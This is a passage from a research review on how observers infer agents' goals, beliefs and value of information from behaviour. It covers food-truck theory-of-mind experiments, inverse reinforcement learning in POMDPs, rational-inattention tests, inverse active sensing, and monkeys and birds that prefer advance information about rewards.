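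They also tested two simplified versions. TrueBel is a full-knowledge model, in which the student knows where every truck is and heads for the best one. In NoObs, the student has beliefs but never updates them. A longer paper by Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, replaced NoObs with two other models. In NoCost, walking takes no effort. MotionHeuristic doesn't model the student's mind, and predicts people's ratings from cues such as movement towards a truck. The table gives each model's correlation with those ratings.

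| Model | Desires, 2011 | Beliefs, 2011 | Desires, 2017 | Beliefs, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian theory of mind | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Full knowledge (TrueBel) | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| No updating (NoObs) | 0.61 | 0.39 | – | – |
| Free walking (NoCost) | – | – | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Movement cues (MotionHeuristic) | – | – | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The two sets of results aren't independent. Both papers describe the same 78 scenarios and the same mix of participants, and both report excluding one man who misunderstood the instructions, so the later paper is probably a fuller analysis of the same data. The 2011 figures cover only the 54 scenarios in which the student had finished his walk, because the unfinished ones had confused people, while the 2017 figures cover 73.

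The full-knowledge model predicts desires fairly well, since people tend to walk towards what they want. It fails on the detours because it cannot adequately explain why the student would pass the Korean truck and then come back. The movement cues predict beliefs as well as the full model does, but they needed ten weights fitted to the ratings and were the worst at predicting desires.

The full model's correlation of 0.91 with people's ratings of desire also comes mostly from differences between types of scenario. The scenarios fall into seven types, according to how many trucks there are and where the student goes. Within a type, the model's predictions had almost no relation to people's desire ratings (a correlation of 0.07), although those ratings hardly varied. For beliefs, the within-type correlation was 0.28.

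The 2017 paper's second experiment was new and much larger, with 176 participants. They saw only the path of someone searching three halls for a food cart, and had to work out which cart was where. They knew that the person liked the Afghan cart best, then the Burmese, then the Colombian, and that either of the first two might be closed. In one case, the person looks into the north hall, walks on until the west hall comes into view, then returns to the north hall to eat. Participants mostly inferred that the Burmese cart was in the north hall and the Afghan cart was in the west, presumably closed. The full model's correlation with participants' judgements was 0.91, compared with 0.63 for full knowledge, 0.46 for free walking and 0.61 for movement cues.

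People seem to treat a detour as a search, and a model that does the same reproduces their judgements well. But this doesn't show that their judgements are accurate, because the student is an animation with no real tastes to compare them with. Baker and colleagues suggest that people may expect others to be more rational than they are. In the 2011 results, the worst disagreements between people and the model mostly came from five scenarios in which the student's route made no sense, no matter what he wanted or believed.

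In Baker and colleagues' model, the student never has the goal of gaining information. He looks behind the building because looking is part of the plan that gets him the best lunch. They note that if the building had a window closer to him than the corner, the model would sometimes predict that he looks through it first, even though he couldn't walk through it to a truck. People naturally say that the student "went to see which truck was there", so they list explicit information-seeking goals as future work.

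### Recovering rewards and uncertainty from simulated agents

Researchers in machine learning and neuroscience usually want to recover an agent's actual goals, regardless of what an onlooker would think. They can check their methods on simulated agents whose goals and beliefs they set themselves.

Choi and Kim (2011), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments*, extended inverse reinforcement learning to POMDPs when most algorithms assumed that the expert could see the whole state. Their method works for problems with finitely many states and actions, like the tiger problem, but not for those where positions and forces vary continuously, like an arm reaching for a cup.

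In inverse rational control, the agent's beliefs about how the world works can also be wrong. Its developers call such an agent "rational but not optimal" because it makes the best choices given its beliefs but may misjudge, for example, how quickly food comes back after it has eaten. The observer looks for the combination of internal model and reward function that makes the agent's behaviour most probable. *Inverse Rational Control* (2018) applied this method to a foraging task and described Bayesian theory of mind as the nearest existing approach. In *Rational thoughts in neural codes*, Wu, Kwon and colleagues (2020) added a way to look for the inferred beliefs in neural activity, which they tested on simulated agents, not on recordings from animals. In a talk on that work, the neuroscientist Xaq Pitkow described training an artificial neural network on a foraging task, inferring its beliefs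 from its behaviour, and then finding the activity in the network that represented them. This check is useful because two explanations that predict the same behaviour may predict different activity.

Kwon, Schrater and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, extended the method to continuous movement. In their test, a "firefly" flashes briefly on a virtual plain, and the agent has to steer to where it was and stop there. There are no landmarks, so the agent can estimate how far it has travelled only from the apparent motion of the ground. An agent that stops short may not care much about the firefly, or it may think it has arrived.

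The researcher can see the agent's path but not what it perceived. Kwon and colleagues therefore drew many possible sequences of perceptions for each path and adjusted the agent's assumed characteristics to make the path as probable as possible on average. The estimates closely matched the true values, but the agent was simulated and belonged to the family of agents the method searches through. Kwon and colleagues showed the match in a plot without error figures, and they didn't compare the method with others because they knew of none that could do the same task.

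*Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems disentangles perceptual uncertainty* (Straub, Koeppl and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that keeps a running estimate of what the agent believes. At each step, the method predicts the agent's next movement, compares it with the real one and corrects the estimate. Straub and colleagues compared it with a standard method that doesn't model the agent's limited perception. They used four tasks: reaching with a two-jointed arm, walking to a target, swinging up a pendulum, and moving a cart while balancing a pole on it. In each task, they tried to recover four numbers: the cost of effort, the cost of still moving at the end, the noise in the agent's movements, and the noise in its perception. The table gives the median error as a fraction of the true value, so 0.11 means that an estimate was typically off by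 11%.

| Task | Straub and colleagues' method | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 0.11 | 0.93 |
| Walking to a target | 0.31 | 1.99 |
| Pendulum | 0.12 | 2.21 |
| Cart and pole | 0.41 | 3.82 |

These differences are large, but they don't all concern goals. Two of the four numbers are noise levels, which methods like the baseline don't normally estimate, and the baseline's estimates of them were particularly poor in the reaching task. The baseline was also at a disadvantage because it wasn't given the forces the agent applied, but it still estimated the noise poorly when Straub and colleagues supplied those forces.

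They also ran a test that is directly relevant to telling exploration from preference. An agent has to reach a target in a room with a light on one side. The further it is from the light, the less accurately it can tell where it is, so a sensible agent goes to the light first, even if that takes it away from the target. Straub and colleagues added a second possible motive, which is that the agent likes being near the light for its own sake. The strength of this liking is *c*, and the observer has to estimate both *c* and the agent's perceptual noise.

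They simulated an agent with no such liking (*c* = 0). Their method correctly inferred that the agent went to the light because it couldn't see well. The baseline inferred that the agent liked that side of the room, the same error as inferring a liking for the box.

In a larger test in the paper's appendix, Straub and colleagues simulated 100 different agents, and the two methods estimated *c* about equally well. Their method was much better at estimating perceptual noise, and the baseline was better at locating the target. Because *c* ranged from 0.01 to 1, every agent liked the light at least a little, so the test left out agents that went to it only for information. The appendix suggests that *c* is hard to estimate because an agent that plans around its own uncertainty already goes to the light, and liking the light barely changes its path. In one example, the method correctly found that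 an agent had no liking for the light, but the paper doesn't show that it measures a real liking better than the baseline does.

The method can separate the two motives because a whole path contains more information than a yes-or-no choice to peek. In these simulations, for instance, agents that skipped the light ended up more scattered around the target. A liking and the value of information are easier to tell apart when the observer can see how the agent moved and how well it did.

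### Computing cost

Finding the best plan in a POMDP is intractable in general, because the agent has to consider every belief state it might reach. In goal inference, the observer has to solve this problem for every reward function under consideration. With seven reward levels for each of three food trucks, there are 343 reward functions, and a fourth truck would raise the number to 2,401.

Researchers avoid much of this work with approximations. Baker and colleagues note that approximate solvers can handle POMDPs with millions of states. Kwon and colleagues trained a single neural network to act well for every combination of characteristics in the family, so they don't need to solve a new planning problem for each guess. Straub and colleagues calculate a plan only near the path the agent took. Fitting a set of 50 paths this way took them between half a minute and two and a half minutes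 on one processor core.

In *Task-Guided IRL in POMDPs that Scales*, Djeumou, Ellis and colleagues (2023) give the algorithm some of the task's requirements, written in a formal language. The algorithm can then learn from few demonstrations in problems with tens of thousands of states. This suits a robot learning a known job, but it is less useful for finding out what an unfamiliar agent wants, because the observer has to know part of the goal already.

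The shortcuts can leave a method unable to represent some kinds of uncertainty. Straub and colleagues represent the agent's beliefs with a bell curve around its best guess. This works for an agent that is unsure how far it has walked, but works badly for one that thinks the prize is in either the left box or the right one, because the curve would peak between the boxes, where the agent is sure there is nothing. They warn that their method will probably be inaccurate in such cases.

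### When the observer is wrong about what the agent can perceive

Joint inference replaces the assumption that the agent knows everything with assumptions about what it can perceive, and these can also be wrong. Suppose the agent in the tiger problem is hard of hearing, so that reports are right only 65% of the time. It should then keep listening until one side has four more reports than the other, which takes about 11 listens on average. An observer who assumes that the agent's hearing is 85% accurate expects about four listens. Even though this observer allows for the agent's uncertainty, the model can explain the extra listening only by a preference the agent doesn't have, a liking for listening strong enough to offset almost all of the penalty for each listen.

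The agent's mistakes could reveal the error. With poor hearing, the agent opens the tiger's door in about 8% of games, whereas an agent with good hearing that listened as much would do so in about one game in a million. So it helps to record outcomes as well as actions, and to estimate the agent's hearing accuracy along with the other unknowns.

Errors in the other direction make real preferences look like information gathering. If the observer underestimates how well the agent hears, some of the listening the agent does for pleasure will look necessary. This is why the smell test on Bean and colleagues' starlings mattered. Birds that could smell the food through the sand would have had less to learn by digging.

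Wrong assumptions about the student's starting beliefs distort estimates of how strong his preference is. An observer who thinks he was 90% sure of finding the Mexican truck need only assume that he likes it 12 points better. If he really thought the chance was 50%, the true difference was at least 30 points. NoObs, which gets the belief updating wrong, can explain why the student turns back only with starting beliefs that people find highly implausible.

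Each extra unknown left to be inferred from the data gives the observer another way to explain the same actions. Straub and colleagues expect ambiguous solutions to become more of a problem as the number of unknowns grows. Their method also needs the observer to supply the general form of the agent's surroundings, perception and cost function, so it can estimate how noisy the agent's eyesight is but can't discover a sense the observer didn't suspect the agent had.

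### What behaviour leaves undetermined

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask how much an observer could learn from unlimited data on an agent's behaviour. They generously assume that the observer knows what the agent is trying to maximise, that the agent always picks the option it thinks is best, and that the agent knows exactly how well each option works in the environment where it is observed. The observer doesn't know the agent's "world model", its picture of why each option works as well as it does.

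In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. Each patient's blood pressure is at one of two levels, and 40% of patients are at level A. For those patients, treatment 1 always works and treatment 0 works half the time. For everyone else, each treatment works a third of the time. Overall, treatment 1 works for 60% of patients and treatment 0 for 40%, so the system chooses treatment 1.

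Suppose all the patients start taking a second drug that puts them at level A. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that agree on everything so far. In one, treatment 1 would now work for 80% of patients and treatment 0 for 20%. In the other, treatment 1 would work for 40% and treatment 0 for 80%. A system with the first model keeps prescribing treatment 1 and a system with the second switches, yet no record of their earlier decisions could distinguish the two systems. The record shows how the treatments work for people who were at level A without the drug, but not how they would work for the other 60% if the drug put them there.

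The observer may still be able to rule out some choices from the record. In the worst case for treatment 1, it fails for all of that 60%, so its success rate is 0.4. In the best case for treatment 0, it works for all of them, so its rate is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. The system might therefore think treatment 1 is worse by as much as 0.4. Swapping the treatments shows that it might think treatment 0 is worse by as much as 0.8, so the observer can rule out neither. But if 95% of patients had been at level A from the start, with the same success rates there, treatment 1 would be better by at least 0.95 − (0.475 + 0.05) ≈ 0.43. The observer could then rule out treatment 0. Bellot and colleagues prove that this worst-case comparison gives the exact limit, and that watching the agent in more environments can only narrow the possibilities. If the agent learns that something has changed but not how, the observer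 can't rule out any choice.

The food-truck model gives definite answers because Baker and colleagues supply the student's world model, in which he knows that walls block his view, that trucks stay where they are and that walking further takes more effort. These assumptions are safe for a person on a campus but much less safe for an unfamiliar animal or a trained AI system, which may have learned a different model of what causes what.

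Goal inference is also harder than the problem Bellot and colleagues start from, because the observer doesn't know the goal. They also consider this case and find that if the observer can assume nothing about how the agent's own goal relates to the measured outcome, behaviour in one environment doesn't limit what the agent might prefer in another. In the treatment example, they then assume that when the measured outcome is good, the outcome is also good by the agent's own standard at least 90% of the time. The agent might still think treatment 1 worse by up to 0.64, or treatment 0 worse by up to 0.82, so even this close a link doesn't determine which treatment it would choose.

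## What does an agent's choice of what to find out reveal about its goals?

Someone at a station who asks which platform the Leeds train leaves from probably wants to go to Leeds. Asking doesn't bring them closer to Leeds, but it would have little point if the answer couldn't change where they walk. Getting information usually takes time, effort or money, so agents tend to seek it when it matters to a choice they care about. Exploration can mislead an observer about what an agent likes, but it is also evidence of what the agent wants, and it sometimes reveals more than the choice that follows.

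### What a paid peek shows

In the two-box example, the agent should peek when *q*·*g* > *c*, where *q* is the chance that its best guess is wrong, *g* is what the prize is worth to it and *c* is the cost of the peek. An observer who sees the agent peek can turn this around:

g ≥ c / q

Suppose the agent is 90% sure that the prize is in the left box and still pays 1 to peek. Then *q* is 0.1, so if the agent has no other motive, the prize must be worth at least 10 to it. If it were 99% sure and paid 1, the prize would have to be worth at least 100. A peek by an agent that is nearly certain therefore reveals more about how much the agent values the prize than a peek by one that has no idea where the prize is. Opening a box without peeking would show only that the agent wants the prize.

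An agent's refusal to pay for information puts an upper limit on how much it values the prize. If the agent is 90% sure and pays 1 to peek but won't pay 1.50, the prize is worth between 10 and 15 to it. An observer who can vary the price can narrow this range further, as long as the agent chooses consistently.

If the observer already knows what the prize is worth, the same peek limits how sure the agent can be:

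q ≥ c / g

If a correct guess wins a prize worth 10, an agent that gives up 1 to peek first must think its best guess has at least a 10% chance of being wrong. If it gives up 4, it must think that chance is at least 40%. An observer who knows neither how much the agent values the prize nor how confident it is learns only that *q*·*g* is at least *c*, where *q* is the agent's estimate of the chance that its best guess is wrong, *g* is the value of the prize to the agent, and *c* is what it gave up to peek. The same choice could come from an agent that cares little about the prize and is very unsure, or from one that cares a lot and is nearly certain.

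Other motives weaken these limits. If the agent also enjoys peeking, and the enjoyment is worth ℓ, the prize need only be worth (*c* − ℓ)/*q*. In the case with 90% confidence, enjoyment worth 0.5 halves the minimum from 10 to 5, and enjoyment worth 1 removes it. The same is true if the agent values information itself.

An agent's choices also put weaker limits on the prize's value if the agent sometimes makes mistakes. Under the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, an agent that is 90% sure pays 1 to peek with probability 0.38 if the prize is worth 5, and with probability 0.73 if it is worth 20. One peek therefore favours a value of 20 over 5 by only about 2 to 1, but a peek in each of ten separate trials favours it by about 740 to 1.

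The observer can learn more if the agent has a choice of questions. Suppose someone hides a key and a biscuit in two boxes, tossing a coin for each to decide which box it goes in. The agent may ask where one of them is, then open one box and keep whatever is inside. Asking about the key raises its chance of getting the key from a half to 1 and leaves its chance of getting the biscuit at a half. If it asks about the biscuit instead, it can be sure of getting the biscuit but has only a half chance of getting the key. So the agent should ask about whichever it values more. Half the time both things are in the same box, and then the observer can't tell which one the agent wanted from the box it opens, but can tell from the question it asked.

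### Learning from mistakes

An observer often can't see how much information an agent gathered. Someone looking at a screen full of dots may be counting them carefully or hardly paying attention. In *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, Caplin and Dean (2015) showed how to reason from the person's mistakes instead. A mistake may be irrational, or the person may have decided that getting the answer right wasn't worth more effort. Caplin and Dean worked out which patterns of mistakes are consistent with such a decision, and how much an observer can then infer about the effort it takes to gather information.

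The observer needs to know how often the person chose each action in each true state of the world, in several problems with different rewards. *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* (Caplin, Martin and colleagues, 2025) reanalyses data of this kind from an experiment by Dean and Neligh. Participants saw 100 red and blue balls and judged whether 49 or 51 were red, with both equally likely. A right answer earned 5, 40, 70 or 95 points, and each point was worth a 1% chance of a fixed cash prize. The table gives the share of trials with each combination of answer and truth, pooled across participants.

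| Points for a right answer | Answered 49, truth 49 | Answered 49, truth 51 | Answered 51, truth 49 | Answered 51, truth 51 | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 67% |
| 40 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 71% |
| 70 | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 72% |
| 95 | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.36 | 75% |

The theory puts two conditions on such data. "No improving action switches", or NIAS, requires people to make good use of whatever they learned. It must be impossible for them to do better by replacing one action with another throughout, for example by answering 51 every time they would have answered 49. In symbols, for every problem *j*, every action *a* the person takes and every alternative *a′*:

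Σ_ω Pⱼ(a, ω) · uⱼ(a, ω) ≥ Σ_ω Pⱼ(a, ω) · uⱼ(a′, ω)

Here ω is the true state, *P*ⱼ(*a*, ω) is how often the person took action *a* in that state, and *u*ⱼ(*a*, ω) is the utility of doing so. The participants pass because each answer was right more often than it was wrong.

"No improving attention cycles", or NIAC, concerns how people divide their attention between problems. Let *V*ⱼ(*P*) be the most a person could earn in problem *j* with the information revealed by the choices *P*:

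Vⱼ(P) = Σ_a max_a′ Σ_ω P(a, ω) · uⱼ(a′, ω)

The condition is that the person couldn't have earned more in total by moving their attention around among the problems:

V₁(P₁) + V₂(P₂) + … + V_J(P_J) ≥ V₁(P₂) + V₂(P₃) + … + V_J(P₁)

Moving attention around doesn't change its total cost, because the person does the same amount of looking overall. If the move would raise their earnings, no cost of information can explain why they put their effort where they did.

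For the problems worth 5 and 40 points, participants earned 0.67 · 5 + 0.71 · 40 = 31.75 points on average. If they had swapped how careful they were with the two problems, they would have earned 0.71 · 5 + 0.67 · 40 = 30.35. They pass this test too, because they were more careful with the problem worth more points.

These numbers also put lower and upper bounds on how much avoiding the extra care was worth to them. In the 5-point problem, the extra care would have earned them another 0.04 · 5 = 0.2 points and they didn't bother, so avoiding it must have been worth at least 0.2 points. In the 40-point problem, they took the extra care and it earned them another 0.04 · 40 = 1.6 points, so avoiding it can't have been worth more than 1.6.

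An observer can use the same argument to learn about goals when the rewards are unknown. Suppose we had only the 5-point row and wanted to know how much participants cared about being right in each state. Let *r*₄₉ and *r*₅₁ be what a right answer is worth to them when the truth is 49 and when it is 51. NIAS requires 0.37 · *r*₄₉ ≥ 0.20 · *r*₅₁ and 0.30 · *r*₅₁ ≥ 0.13 · *r*₄₉. So if participants care about being right at all, *r*₄₉ must be between about 0.54 and 2.3 times *r*₅₁. This range includes the true ratio of 1 but is fairly wide.

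Suppose instead that we knew participants were right 67% of the time in one session and 75% in another, but not what they could win. If a right answer was worth *s* in the first session and *t* in the second, NIAC requires 0.67 · *s* + 0.75 · *t* ≥ 0.75 · *s* + 0.67 · *t*, which simplifies to *t* ≥ *s*, so the stakes must have been at least as high in the session where people were more accurate. This inference assumes that reaching a given accuracy took the same effort in both sessions, so it would fail if people were more tired in one session or the balls were easier to count in one.

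It also assumes that people can look harder when they want to. If someone's powers of perception were fixed, their accuracy in this task would be the same at every reward and would reveal nothing about the stakes. Caplin and colleagues devised a test of this, which requires that nobody could do better in a problem by using the information they gathered in another:

Vᵢ(Pᵢ) ≥ Vᵢ(Pⱼ) for every pair of problems i and j

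The ball data fail the test, since participants would have earned 3.55 points instead of 3.35 in the 5-point problem if they had looked as carefully as they did when 40 points were at stake. Data from a dot-counting task also fail, as do data from a task of recognising the most common shape, at all four levels of difficulty. In an angle-judging task, though, higher rewards had no clear effect, so an observer could not infer the stakes from how well people performed. Caplin and colleagues suggest that people may reach the limit of their perception in this task even for small rewards.

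The shape data also violated NIAC before any allowance for chance, so the costly-information theory doesn't fit every task perfectly either. Caplin and colleagues report a similar analysis of a machine-learning algorithm that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. Its predictions passed NIAS and NIAC but failed the test for fixed capacity, as did the choices of the people counting balls.

### How a doctor weighs errors, delay and tests

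An observer who can see each step of an investigation can estimate more than a range. In *Inverse Active Sensing*, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2020) study agents, such as doctors making a diagnosis, that choose which tests to order, when to stop and what to conclude. A doctor may run out of time if the patient develops complications. Complications may be more likely with some diseases or some tests, so the most informative test isn't always the best one to order.

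Jarrett and van der Schaar suppose that the doctor tries to keep a total loss as low as possible. The loss has three parts:

- a penalty *A*(*d*) for a wrong diagnosis when the patient really has disease *d*
- a penalty *B*(*d*) for reaching no diagnosis in time
- the cost of each test, multiplied by a weight *C*(*t*) for how much the doctor minds ordering test *t*

The observer looks for the penalties and weights that make the doctor's tests and diagnoses most probable, using a Boltzmann rule to allow for slips. The observer sees the test results and assumes the doctor started with known odds and updated them correctly, so there is no need to guess what the doctor believed, unlike in joint inference of beliefs and goals.

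The peeking rule shows why an agent's choice of tests reveals information about these penalties. If a doctor is 98% sure that a patient is fit for surgery but orders another test anyway, the test can remove at most a 2% chance of missing a condition. A doctor who cares only about errors and the downsides of testing must therefore consider missing a condition at least 50 times as bad as ordering the test. Real tests are imperfect, so the ratio would have to be even higher.

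In Jarrett and van der Schaar's main medical example, a doctor has one test for conditions that could complicate surgery. They simulated 300 cases with a penalty of 0.75 for missing such a condition and 0.25 for a false alarm. With these penalties, a doctor who had to decide at once should clear a patient only if the chance of a hidden condition is below 25%. Their method correctly inferred that the doctor took missed conditions more seriously than false alarms, and the penalties it found most probable matched the true ones.

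They also simulated a hospital that secretly favours one of two tests for the same disease, and compared its 300 cases with 1,000 from other hospitals that favour neither. The method detected the bias as a lower cost weight for the favoured test. This is a preference for a way of finding out, like a liking for peeking, and the observer can detect it because the hospital has an alternative. But the weights can't be negative, so the method can't represent a doctor who earns money from a test and would order it even if it were useless. It would have to attribute the extra tests to something else, perhaps by overestimating how much the doctor fears a mistake.

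All the doctors were simulated, and the observer knew how reliable the tests were and how likely each disease was. Real doctors may misjudge both. Jarrett and van der Schaar also note that the weights describe what a doctor's behaviour in effect prioritises, whether or not the doctor thinks that way. In another of their examples, the simulated doctor looks only one test ahead and needs less certainty to diagnose one disease than another. When they modelled this doctor as a perfect planner, the difference in certainty appeared as a greater fear of missing the first disease. A hospital checklist could produce the same behaviour in a doctor without that fear.

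### Agents that are still learning what pays

Some agents can learn how good an option is only by trying it. Their early choices can show how much worse one option is than another, even though those choices aren't preferences in the ordinary sense. For example, an observer can infer this when an agent drops options one at a time, following a rule the observer knows.

Guo and colleagues also make estimates for an agent that picks the option with the highest sum of average payoff so far and a bonus. The bonus shrinks as the agent tries the option more often. In one version it is √(2 · ln *T* / *n*), where *T* is the total number of rounds and *n* is the number of times the agent has tried the option.

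Suppose there are two options with payoffs between 0 and 1, and in 10,000 rounds the agent picks the worse one 200 times. The worse option's bonus is then about 0.30, and the better option's is about 0.04. The agent switches between them when their totals of average payoff plus bonus are nearly equal, so the worse option's average payoff must be lower by about 0.30 − 0.04 = 0.26. The observer can calculate this gap without seeing any payoffs. But if the agent's actual bonuses were half as large as the observer assumed, the true gap would be 0.13.

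Guo and colleagues prove that, for both kinds of agent, their estimates improve with exploration as fast as any method's could. The method needs only one record of one agent, and simulations, some based on real data about battery charging and gene expression, support the proofs. However, the agents face the same few options every time, and their choices don't change the situation they face next.

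Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from a Learner*, study problems where actions do have such consequences. In their example, Alice learns a game by playing against her grandfather until she can beat him, while Bob, who doesn't share a language with them, watches her strategy improve. Under standard inverse reinforcement learning, Bob would wait until he had an expert to watch. Jacq and colleagues instead have him assume that each change in Alice's play is an improvement and infer her goal from those changes.

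Jacq and colleagues model the learner as estimating how good each action would be if it otherwise carried on as before, then shifting its choices towards the better ones. An observer who compares the learner's behaviour before and after a shift can work out which actions the learner had come to think were better. They had an observer watch agents that used various learning algorithms, then trained the observer on the reward function it had inferred. On tasks with discrete moves and tasks with continuous movement, the observer could outperform the agent it had watched. This is good evidence that the inferred rewards were useful, though not that they were exactly the agent's own.

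The method depends on the learner getting better. If Alice gave up a good opening because she was unlucky with it once, Bob would take this as evidence that the opening was bad.

Later work makes more specific assumptions about how the agent learns. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) assumes that the agent repeatedly adjusts the numbers that control its behaviour in the direction that raises its expected reward most steeply. The observer looks for the reward function that explains each adjustment, but has to see those numbers, which is rarely possible with a person or an animal. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024), the observer only has to see what the agent did in each situation, but also has to know the agent's learning rate, which sets how large the adjustments are. Doubling every reward has the same effect on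 each adjustment as doubling the learning rate, so an observer who didn't know the rate couldn't tell an agent with large rewards from a fast learner.

In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019), Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study a person who doesn't yet know their own preferences. The person repeatedly picks one of several options and finds out how much they like it. A robot assistant sees what they pick but not how much they enjoy it. Chan and colleagues work out conditions under which the robot can succeed, and find that people who choose better on their own don't necessarily do better with the robot's help.

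For example, suppose a person will enjoy dish A 80% of the time and dish B 40% of the time, but neither they nor the robot knows this. The person could try each dish three times and then always order whichever went better, tossing a coin if the dishes tie. People who do this settle on dish A about 84% of the time, and in the long run they enjoy about 74% of their meals. The person could instead order the same dish again after a good meal and switch after a bad one. People who do this never settle on one dish, and in the long run they enjoy only 70% of their meals.

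But if the robot knows that a person switches after every bad meal, it can tell from each order whether they liked the last one. By keeping count, it can learn that they like A more and recommend it every time, so that they enjoy 80% of their meals. It can't do this for someone who tried each dish three times and then settled on one, because it sees only which dish they settled on. If they chose wrongly, it would repeat their mistake. The person who switches chooses worse alone but ends up better off with the robot's help, because their choices reveal more about what they experienced. A robot that assumed each order showed which dish the person preferred would conclude only that the switcher slightly favours A and keeps changing their mind.

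### How people read each other's searching

People can often tell from movement alone what someone is trying to learn. In *Seeing and understanding epistemic actions*, Croom, Zhou and Firestone (2023) filmed volunteers shaking a closed box to work out how many objects were inside in one round, and what shape they were in the other. Other people then watched silent videos of the same volunteer in both rounds, without seeing the volunteer's face, and judged which round was which, where random guessing would be right half the time.

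| What was in the box | What the observers knew | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or 15 coins in the number round, a sphere or cube in the shape round | Detailed account of the game | 76.2% |
| 9, 12 or 16 coins in the number round, a sphere, cylinder or cube in the shape round | Detailed account of the game | 65.9% |
| 20 small cubes in both rounds | Detailed account of the game | 63.7% |
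| 20 small cubes in both rounds | Only that some players wanted the number and others the shape | 63.7% |

The third experiment is the most important because the box's contents were the same whether players were judging number or shape. Coins and a cube move differently in a box, so observers of the earlier videos might have noticed that difference rather than what the player was trying to do. In the third experiment, any difference could come only from the players, who didn't know they were shaking the same cubes each time. Players often shook the box up and down to judge number and tilted it from side to side to judge shape. The second experiment used a harder game, in which only 4 of 18 players got both answers right. Observers did better than chance even with players who got both wrong, so they can sometimes tell what someone is trying to find out even when that person fails.

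In a fifth experiment, Croom and colleagues asked observers an open question about why the people were shaking the boxes. Three quarters answered that the people were trying to find something out. So most people don't need a prompt to see this behaviour as information-seeking, at least when someone only shakes a closed box.

An accuracy of 64% is well above chance, but it means more than a third of judgements were wrong. Observers in the first four experiments also knew that the players wanted information and only had to judge which kind. It may be harder to tell whether someone wants information at all. Croom and colleagues point out in *Learning or doing?* (2024) that a person may shake a container to find out what's inside or just to shuffle the contents.

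Young children also seem to consider how much effort it takes to look. Aboody, Zhou and Jara-Ettinger (2021), in *In Pursuit of Knowledge*, showed 48 four- and five-year-olds two puppets, a strong one that lifted boxes easily and a weak one that struggled. Both puppets declined the experimenter's offer to lift a box and see what was underneath. When asked which puppet already knew what was there, 75% of the children chose the strong one. Another 48 children saw both puppets lift the box, and 67% chose the weak one as the puppet that really wanted to know.

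Both answers follow from the peeking rule. Suppose lifting the box takes the strong puppet 1 unit of effort and the weak puppet 5. If both refuse, we learn that the information is worth less than 1 unit to the strong puppet, but only that it is worth less than 5 to the weak one. If both lift the box, only the weak puppet must value the information at 5 or more. Aboody and colleagues ran control versions in which neither puppet got the offer, and concluded that the children weren't simply assuming that strong puppets know more.

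However, a strong puppet that won't lift a box may know what is underneath or may not care. In asking the questions, the experimenter told the children that one of the puppets already knew, so they never had to choose between those explanations.

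## When is finding out a goal in itself?

Suppose the agent in the two-box game no longer chooses a box. Someone else has already picked the box it will get, so a peek would only tell it a little sooner whether it has won. The value of information is now zero, so an agent that wants only the prize should never pay to peek. If it pays anyway, it may simply want to know whether it has won, though an observer may conclude that it likes the act of peeking.

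When an agent values finding out for its own sake, its exploration is itself a preference. Telling the agent where the prize is won't reveal this motive, because a curious agent stops looking once it knows, just as an agent that wants the prize does. An observer can distinguish the two motives only by seeing whether the agent still looks when it can't use the answer.

### Animals that choose to know

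In *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards*, Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka (2009) trained two macaques to choose between two coloured targets by looking at one. A few seconds later, the monkey got a big or a small drink of water, with equal probability whichever colour it chose. One colour produced a symbol that showed which drink was coming, and the other produced a symbol picked at random. One monkey chose the informative colour about 80% of the time, and the other almost every time.

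A monkey that knows what is coming might be able to enjoy the water more, for example by tensing its cheeks to swish it around. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka therefore ran a second task in which an informative symbol always appeared before the water, so the monkey could always prepare. The monkey chose only whether to find out at once or slightly later. Both monkeys still preferred to find out at once, and when the experimenters swapped the meanings of the colours, the monkeys switched their choices too.

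The experimenters also recorded from 47 cells that they took to be dopamine neurons, which fire when an animal's prospects of reward improve. These cells tended to fire more when the informative target appeared and less when the uninformative one did. In the monkey whose choices varied from day to day, the difference was larger on days when it chose information more often (correlation of 0.44). So the brain seems to treat news about water somewhat as it treats water. But as Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka acknowledge, this doesn't explain why the news is valuable.

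The monkeys gave up no water for advance information, but some birds give up a lot of food for it. *On the value of advanced information about delayed rewards* describes the usual task. If a hungry bird chooses the informative option, 20% of the time it sees a signal that is followed by food 10 seconds later, and 80% of the time it sees a different signal and gets nothing. If it chooses the uninformative option, the signals don't predict whether food will come, and food follows half the time. The uninformative option yields 2.5 times as much reward, yet pigeons, starlings, rats, macaques and human gamblers have all preferred the informative one.

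In *Irrational choice and the value of information*, six starlings ended up choosing the informative option 99.9% of the time. According to *Suboptimal Choice in Pigeons*, animals in such experiments sometimes accept as little as 10% of the food they could have had. In *Gambling-like behavior in pigeons*, birds without informative signals mostly chose the option that gave more food and earned an average of 91.5 rewards over the last five sessions, compared with 51.2 when they had the signals.

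Animals don't always prefer information to other rewards. In *Hungry pigeons prefer sooner rare food over later likely food*, hungry pigeons preferred a shorter wait for food to faster information. However, they were indifferent between faster information and a higher chance of food, even though a hungry bird might be expected to choose the food. After they had eaten, they had no preference among the three.

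### Paying for useless news

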